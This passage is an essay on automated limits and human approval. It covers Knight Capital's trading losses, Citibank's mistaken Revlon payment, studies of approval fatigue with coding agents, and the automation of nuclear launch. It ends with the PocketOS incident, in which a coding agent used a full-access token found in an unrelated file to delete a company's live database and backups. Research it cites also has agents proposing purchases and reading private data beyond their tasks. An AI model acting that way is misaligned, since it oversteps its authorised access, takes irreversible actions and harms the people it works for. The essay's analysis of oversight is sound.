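People also have to decide what happens when something goes wrong. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to diagnose the router while it continued to trade. An automatic limit stops the trading without waiting for them, which gives them time to find the fault and decide when to restart.

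### Limits that are too tight or too loose

An automatic limit will sometimes stop legitimate trading. At a firm the size of Knight, customers would then have to send their orders elsewhere, and the firm might be left holding shares it was about to sell. But if the limit is too loose, it may not stop a faulty program until most of the damage is done.

The table estimates what Knight would have lost if a limit had stopped the router once the unwanted positions reached a given size. It assumes that the positions grew steadily and that Knight lost 6.9% of the value it had accumulated.

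| Unwanted positions when trading stops | Time taken to reach them | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $34 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| $5 billion | 34 minutes | $344 million |

An exposure limit of $500 million would have kept the loss close to Knight's earlier loss on Facebook, which it had survived. A firm that can afford to lose B should stop at an exposure of B/(1 − r), where r is the share it expects to recover, but r is hard to estimate beforehand. If Knight had thought it might lose 20% on the way out, a $35 million loss limit would have allowed only $175 million of exposure.

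Knight could not have applied a $500 million limit to the whole firm, because at the end of June it already held about $1.6 billion of shares and had sold short another $1.3 billion in its normal business. A firm-wide limit of, say, $3.5 billion would have allowed normal trading and stopped the router after about four minutes, with a loss of around $41 million. The account that received the unwanted trades could have had a much lower limit, because it was meant to hold positions only temporarily.

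Such a limit would probably be worth having even if it sometimes stopped legitimate trading. Suppose it did so twice a year, at a cost of $1 million each time, and reduced the loss from a runaway router from $461 million to $41 million. It would pay for itself if such a failure happened more than once every 210 years. These costs are invented, but false alarms would have to be very expensive to change the conclusion, and the calculation excludes the additional harm of nearly losing the firm.

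Some checks should cause very few false alarms, such as the SEC's suggestion to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. A router has no legitimate reason to keep buying shares for an order that is already complete, so a program could stop it without anyone deciding how much Knight could afford to lose.

The law does not leave the limit entirely to the firm's own appetite for risk. In its 2021 guidance *Market Access*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, repeats the rule's aim that brokers should not endanger themselves, other market participants or the financial system. Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss in 2012, but some other traders also got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and they had no say in its limits.

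Regulators still rely on firms to test their controls. FINRA's 2022 guidance, *Market Access Rule*, describes periodic testing as the basis for the chief executive's annual certificate. Knight had tested its controls too, but mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked as intended. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. A more useful test would have simulated a router that kept sending orders, to see whether anything stopped it.

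## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment: when human approval fails

Knight's router traded too fast for anyone to approve its orders, but Citibank's rules required three people to approve each loan payment. On 11 August 2020, all three approved a payment that they believed would send $7.8 million of interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders, but it also sent those lenders $894 million of Citibank's own money.

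Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and had until September 2023 to repay it. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected payments from Revlon and passed them on to the lenders. According to the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal ruling in the case, investors regarded Revlon as deeply insolvent by August 2020. They were trading pieces of the loan for 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

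### Three approvals of one mistake

That August, five of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five the interest they had earned, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders' interest at the same time. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. To trigger the interest payments, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal "wash account".

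By default, Flexcube sent money out by wire. Under the bank's manual, staff who wanted to keep the principal in the bank had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but the staff handling this payment entered it only in PRINCIPAL.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment and a "checker" verified it, both working for Wipro, an Indian contractor. The "approver," a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, gave final consent. All three wrongly believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The checker told the manager by email that the principal was going there, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

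Flexcube then showed the checker a warning: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." He clicked "yes" to continue, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The warning gave no amount, so he could not tell from it whether the bank was about to send $7.8 million or $902 million.

Adding the amount to the warning might not have helped. Screenshots taken after the payment listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as "Amount Paid", but the maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger sum had gone to the wash account. A useful warning would have had to show how much was leaving the bank.

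All three people misunderstood the fields in the same way, and nothing in the ruling suggests that they were tired or careless. Extra reviewers add little when they share a misunderstanding, as with AI systems that share a weakness. A simple program could have compared the interest money Revlon had just sent in with the $902 million going out, without relying on anyone's understanding of the fields. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

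### Two years of not knowing whether the payment was reversible

The checker discovered the problem at about 9 the next morning, during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. The manager first blamed the software and didn't establish until the afternoon that staff had left two fields unset. At about 2:25 p.m., Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal.

Citibank could not reverse the payment itself. Managers representing about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

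They had a strong incentive to refuse. The day before the payment, a lender could have sold a $10 million piece of the loan for $2 million or $3 million. Now it had $10 million in cash and would lose at least $7 million by returning it. Relations were already bad. Nine of the ten managers had authorised a lawsuit accusing Revlon and Citibank of improperly removing the loan's collateral, and their lawyers filed it about 20 minutes before Citibank sent its first recall notices.

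Citibank began suing within a week, and the court kept the payment recoverable by ordering the managers not to move the money until the trial was over. In New York, someone who receives a mistaken payment generally has to return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust.

The managers relied on an exception called the discharge-for-value rule. It lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not cause the mistake by misrepresentation and had no notice of it. New York's highest court had endorsed the rule in *Banque Worms* in 1991. In that case, a bank had mistakenly repaid nearly $2 million of a client's loan after the client cancelled the instruction, and the court let the lender keep the money.

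In 2021, in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York applied this precedent and ruled for the lenders. He held that the question was whether they had notice of the mistake when the money arrived, before Citibank asked for it back, and he found that they did not. The payments matched to the penny what Revlon owed, and Citibank's accompanying notices described the interest as "due", which under the loan agreement suggested that Revlon was repaying the loan.

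The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021) pointed out that Citibank checked its wires rigorously, but that Furman found that the industry had no such controls on payment notices. A clearer notice might have strengthened Citibank's case for recovering $500 million by making it easier to argue that the lenders should have spotted the mistake.

On 8 September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned the judgment because the managers had notice of the mistake and because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. When Citibank paid them, the loan was not due for another three years. Four of the ten managers had learned of the principal payment before Citibank's notices reached them, but none of the four asked Citibank or Revlon about it. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire*, another law firm's analysis, concludes that the rule now protects only a creditor whose debt is already payable and who has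 no reason to inquire about a mistake.

The amount at stake was $894 million throughout, but the share Citibank could recover appeared to change. It was at least 43% once some lenders had returned what they had received, seemed to stay at 43% after the first judgment, and rose to nearly 100% after the appeal. Nobody could have estimated it reliably before the payment, because it depended on whether the lenders would cooperate and how two courts would interpret *Banque Worms*.

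Recovering the principal also did not make up for the delay. If Citibank could have earned 2% a year on the $504 million, losing the use of it for 25 months cost about $21 million, before legal fees and any interest it might recover. Revlon filed for bankruptcy during the delay, in June 2022, so Citibank could not count on collecting from Revlon if it lost to the lenders.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

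Approval can also fail when the reviewer understands how the system works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook evidence against it. Approval fatigue is a form of habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it. Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but a reviewer with automation bias might wrongly approve the first request.

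Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of requests, according to an early company figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

If 97% of the agent's commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not show that people are reviewing badly. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

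Habituation seems to explain the decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The rest could come from automation bias, not understanding the commands, or having little to lose, since the testers were not working on their own projects. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Anthropic ran the experiment to support its "auto mode", which replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is a large advantage, but the company was testing its own product, and its announcement does not give the number of safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic still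 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although the experiment gives no evidence that they would do that well.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects.

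This pattern fits habituation, but the reviewers could also have learned to get better code from their agents. The changes did not get smaller, so size does not explain the pattern, but they could have contained fewer mistakes. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, these figures do not show how many errors the reviewers missed.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. So when a person approves the same kind of action 50 times, a company should not assume that the person has come to trust it.

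A company's settings can therefore require human approval that does little in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate if its approvers sign everything. It proposes planting errors to test approvers, and also measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

### What people want to approve

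People may want to approve an action even if they are poor at catching mistakes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers rated them | Trust | Wish for approval |
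|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students particularly wanted control over the email, although the stakes were higher in the assignment task. The researchers suggest that this was because sending the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone did not have this effect.

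However, the two tasks differed in other ways. OpenClaw sent the email itself, but in the assignment task it only identified the file, which the student could check before submitting. The researchers had labelled both tasks irreversible, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of irreversibility. The students may have cared more about approving actions than approving advice. They also all did the tasks in the same order. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 identified this as a concern. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered, and recommend an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately.

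One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. This is a reason to ask for approval even if the agent never makes a mistake, because the student has authority over what goes out in their name. A limit on affordable losses would not protect that authority, since sending an email costs nothing.

### Asking less often

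If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, one remedy is to send fewer. Some agents do this by working in a sandbox, a closed environment where their commands can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. But fewer requests improve review only if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

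*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a test in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent during a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

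One group had to approve or reject all 18 actions, and approved 40% of the seven unnecessary ones. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically, and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven unnecessary ones. They approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, so cutting the requests by almost half did not make them stricter.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most of the decisions rather than settling them calmly beforehand, as a loss limit would allow. They received 10.9 requests on average and approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unnecessary actions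 than the group that reviewed everything.

The comparison with the third group is imperfect. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra people only for that group. People who had chosen "never" did not see the actions they had banned, so the remaining requests came from more permissive rules. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. For example, most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked for the call.

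The average session lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for serious fatigue, so Yan's results don't rule out that fewer requests would help someone who receives hundreds a day. But Anthropic's testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in their sessions, so reducing fatigue might raise their success rate to only about 17%.

Asking people to approve larger decisions may help more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. This suggests that users are reading the plans, but it isn't evidence that they catch more mistakes, since they may be rejecting plans to refine them.

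A worse way for users to reduce the number of approval requests is to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically.

### Saying what will happen

The same paper reports 31 cases in which the approval request was uninformative, such as one that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Citibank's warning was similarly uninformative because it correctly described a wire leaving the bank but left out the consequence that mattered.

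*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better approval requests lead to better decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

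The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
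| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was associated with much better decisions, but those decisions took about twice as long. Whether stating the consequence helped beyond providing the log is less clear. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions.

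These reviewers also worked under unusually favourable conditions. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert. In a job where one request in a thousand is unsafe, people might start clicking through even the best screen.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should also show how recoverable an action is. This seems sensible, but neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of telling people that they could not undo an action. Such a message could also be hard to write. At Citibank, an accurate one would have told the checker that the bank might recover the money if the lenders agreed to return it or a court ordered them to.

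### Independent reviewers and a delay before payment

Citibank's approver could have checked the payment independently by working out from Revlon's instructions that $7.8 million should leave the bank and comparing that figure with the total going out by wire. Instead, he repeated in his reply what the checker had told him by email, that the principal was staying in the bank.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much human review adds to an automated check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught six of those, compared with about 16 if they had been equally likely to catch any command. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a reviewer with more expertise, or a program that works differently, might add more.

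A delay before settlement gives any check more time to catch a mistake. Citibank found its mistake about 15 hours after sending the money. If it had held very large payments until the following afternoon, it could have cancelled this one without anyone's permission. At 5% interest, holding the $7.8 million for a day would have cost the lenders about $1,070 in total.

The delay would have worked only because the bank compared its payments with its records the next morning. If it had instead asked the same three people to confirm the payment again, they would probably have approved it.

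None of the experiments described here tested a second human reviewer or a delay, so the case for using either against this kind of mistake rests on what happened at Citibank. A delay also does more harm when the other side won't wait. For example, an agent that has to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale can't hold the order overnight.

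## Nuclear launch: when being unable to withdraw has strategic value

Citibank eventually recovered nearly all of its mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and no payment could make up for the destruction of a city. The recoverable share r is zero, and no country could bear the loss, so both tests count against letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. But game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, offers an argument for doing so, because being unable to withdraw can have strategic value.

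### How losing a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people doubt a threat when carrying it out would hurt the person making it, and that this person can remove the doubt by making it impossible to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who hoped to scare it away has less reason to attack.

Suppose country A is deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack on country B. The payoffs are invented.

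- If A does not attack, both countries get 0.
- If A attacks, B has a choice:
  - If B does not retaliate, A gets 10 and B gets −100.
  - If B retaliates, A gets −100 and B gets −110.

Game theorists solve a tree like this by starting with the last decision. Once A has attacked, retaliation saves nobody in B and invites another strike, so B does better by holding back. A can predict this, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks.

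Now suppose B first installs a device that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off. A would lose 100 by attacking, so A does not attack, and B gets 0 instead of −100. B gains by giving up the choice of whether to retaliate. The planner in the valley example could not gain this way, because no opponent was watching which options she kept.

The device works only if A knows about it and believes that B cannot stop it. If B kept a secret off switch, B would want to use it after an attack, and A might attack if it suspected the switch existed.

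Deterrence does not require certain retaliation. Suppose A gains 10 from attacking if B does not retaliate and loses 100 if B does. A then expects to lose by attacking if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 9%. B's leaders might retaliate out of anger, or its officers might follow standing orders, so A would be taking a great risk if it assumed the chance was lower. With these payoffs, B deters A as well by leaving the decision to people as by giving it to a machine that is certain to retaliate.

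Automation would add more credibility to threats that are harder to believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a border dispute. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, accepts that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory. But scholars disagree sharply about whether nuclear threats work for other purposes.

### What the Soviet Union built

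The Soviet Union built something like B's device, the Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and it reportedly entered service in 1985.

Accounts differ on whether a person would have made the final decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable, while *Out of the Loop Again* calls it semiautonomous. In the latter account, the system would treat a lost communications link as a sign that the leaders were dead and transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter reportedly also used sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors, light and radioactivity.

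If an official did have the final say, he would have faced the same choice as B at the end of the game tree, with the same reasons to hold back. Perimeter would then have solved the problem of leaders being unable to give the order, but not of their being unwilling.

An automatic retaliation system cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that if the Soviets did deploy one, they did not tell the Americans. The paper describes a different purpose, which was to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders to "use or lose" their missiles when they received an ambiguous warning. For that purpose, only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait for better information, so an automatic response might have given people more time to decide.

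### When the gain outweighs the risk

B's device is credible because nobody can stop it, and for the same reason it is dangerous if it responds to an attack that is not happening. The following inequality is only an illustration. Let a₀ be the yearly chance of an attack without the device and a₁ the chance with it. Let H be the harm an attack would do, f the added yearly chance of a launch on a false warning, and M the harm of that launch. The device helps only if

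(a₀ − a₁) × H > f × M.

Suppose the device cuts the annual chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.05%, and a mistaken launch would do as much harm as an attack. The device is then worth having only if it would cause a mistaken launch less than once every 2,000 years on average. B's engineers could not establish this from experience, because they would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident. They could test the parts and run simulations, but Knight's tests missed the combination of faults that nearly destroyed the firm.

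The device also cannot reduce the chance of an attack by more than a₀. If the possibility that people will retaliate already makes an attack very unlikely, the device can add little.

The inequality overstates the case for the device because it leaves out two risks. Any attack that still happened would do more harm, since retaliation would always follow. And if A responded by building its own device, a false warning on either side could start a war. The result also depends on whose harm B counts. A mistaken launch would kill people in A who had no say in the decision, and a government that gave their deaths no weight would accept a larger f.

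### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

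Petrov suspected a false alarm. Against protocol, he waited for other evidence instead of immediately reporting an attack to his superiors, and none arrived. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellites' missile warning.

In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He admitted he had never been certain. His own recollections are the main evidence of what he was thinking that night.

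His doubts made statistical sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a satellite system never misses a real attack but gives a false warning one night a year. Radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those false warnings.

| | Chance of an attack that night, before any warning | After a satellite warning | After radar confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 78% |
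| Night in a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 99.7% |

On an ordinary night, a warning from the satellites alone is almost certainly false, because real attacks are much rarer than faults. In a crisis the same warning is far more believable, so a false alarm is more dangerous. The last column assumes that the satellites and the radar fail for different reasons.

Petrov's story is only one case, so it cannot prove that a person must be involved in nuclear decisions, though it is often told as if it did. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single correct judgement is compatible with officers in his position being right only 5% of the time. Petrov also had no authority to launch, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have rejected the warning for the same reasons he did.

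The Petrov case also doesn't show that a person was necessary. A program that required radar confirmation before reporting an attack would have waited too, and another officer might have followed the protocol. Petrov's advantage was knowing what a real attack would probably look like, and the system's designers had not used that knowledge.

An automatic system might have been safer that night than a leader prepared to launch on a satellite warning, because sunlight on clouds would not have produced the tremors and radioactivity that Perimeter's sensors were reportedly designed to detect. The risk depends on what evidence triggers a launch as well as on who or what evaluates it.

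An American false alarm four years earlier began when someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command on 9 November 1979. Air-defence planes took off, but routine checks revealed the mistake in less than six minutes, as Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) recounts. Commanders recalled the planes, none of which carried nuclear weapons. Because they could reverse this first response, they did not have to be sure of an attack before making it.

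### A few minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detecting the launch, assessing it and sending orders use up part of that time. A president who wanted to fire before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide.

In ten minutes, a president cannot investigate a satellite fault or do much to find out what the other government intends. He would see a summary prepared by other people or machines and choose from plans drawn up years before. He would formally have the authority to decide, but he might have no more chance of noticing a mistake than Citibank's approver had.

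Operators had even less time in 2003, during the Iraq war, when an automated US missile defence system accidentally shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. They had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

The US Department of Defense would describe those operators as "on the loop", because they could stop the system but it could fire without their consent. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target without their authorisation. Putting the operators in the loop might not have saved the plane, because they trusted the system and would probably have authorised the shot. They lacked an independent way to check the target and enough time to use it.

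### Why survivable forces make waiting affordable

A country can give its leaders more time by making sure that its weapons would survive an attack. Let w be the chance that a warning is real, and L what the country would lose by waiting if it is. M is again the harm of a mistaken launch. Launching at once is better than waiting only if

w × L > (1 − w) × M.

After a satellite warning on an ordinary night, L would have to be about 270 times M to justify launching. During a crisis, about 2.7 times M would be enough, and if radar then confirmed the warning, even a small L would be enough. So a country with a large L could be under pressure to launch just when its leaders are most frightened.

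L can seem large if the attack would destroy a country's missiles in their silos, but it is close to zero if the country also has submarines at sea, which are very hard to find and could retaliate hours or days later. Waiting is then better unless the warning is practically certain, and by then the leaders would have little reason to hurry.

The game tree gives a reason to doubt L even for a country with vulnerable missiles. If B does not want to retaliate once deterrence has failed, it loses little when its missiles are destroyed. Launching quickly makes sense only if it would destroy weapons that A has not yet fired, or if a reputation for launching quickly would have deterred A. The second reason is Schelling's argument again, and a false warning would do the same harm.

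Submarines protect the weapons but not the leaders who can order their use. Britain deals with this through letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters serve the same purpose as Perimeter, but a person makes the decision beforehand, with time to think. The commander still has to judge whether the government has been destroyed or the radio has failed.

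### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

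Britain, France and the United States had already made a broader commitment in 2022, to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, also lists statements supporting human control from Russia, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. In its report to a 2026 conference, Russia said human judgement plays a decisive role. Yet it opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it.

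In the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The advocacy group Encode interprets this as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people authorise any use of the weapons (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

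| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the US, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Human control and involvement in "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned |
| US act for fiscal year 2025 | Human action needed to carry out the president's decision | AI allowed in early warning, on Encode's reading |
| India, 2026 | Human control | Not mentioned |

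Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept rules that others propose. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

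France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also given on behalf of Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. It also repeated the three countries' 2022 promise, so they were not openly disputing that people should make the launch decision.

In 2026, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held a four-week review conference. Proposals for human control of nuclear command initially had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). But negotiators removed the language on AI from the final draft, and InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. The conference ended without an agreed document. Wording about Iran was a major reason, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), so the outcome is weak evidence of how much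 support human control had.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. As relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), neither account mentions nuclear weapons.

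Two weeks later, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

### Warning and advice

A promise about the launch decision would not have protected the check that Petrov provided. If a program had sent Oko's warning straight to the Soviet leaders, a person would still have decided whether to launch, so the Soviet Union could have kept a promise like the one Biden and Xi made. But the leaders would have received a false warning that nobody had questioned.

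The 2022 promise covers the information that reaches a leader, but it does not define "critical" actions or what counts as involvement. An officer who forwards whatever the software reports is involved, at least formally. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the promise.

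AI could also influence a launch by advising on it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and crossing a nuclear threshold typically led to counter-escalation. Opponents escalated against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because its reputation for restraint led them to expect no aggressive response, much as A attacks B in the game tree. These results describe how models treat each other in a game, not how governments would behave. But a leader with ten minutes to decide would have little time to judge whether an AI's advice was reasonable or reflected the same tendencies.

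Promises of "human control" would be more useful if they specified what evidence a leader must have before launching. A government could, for example, require confirmation from two kinds of sensor that fail for different reasons, or rule out launching before a nuclear explosion has occurred. A country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack would give up little by adopting either rule. Other governments would find compliance hard to verify, but that is also true of a promise of human control.

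## Databases deleted by coding agents: making an action reversible instead of asking first

Unlike a missile launch, a database deletion can be made reversible. The company that stores the data can decide in advance whether a deletion takes effect at once and how many copies to keep elsewhere. In two well-known cases, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live data, which seemed lost at first but turned out to be recoverable.

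### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with a hosting company, Railway. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. The founder, Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

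PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.

To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave whoever held it full power over the account, including deleting volumes.

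The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live data. Railway's system checked the token and deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm. The whole process took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

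### What Railway recovered, and when

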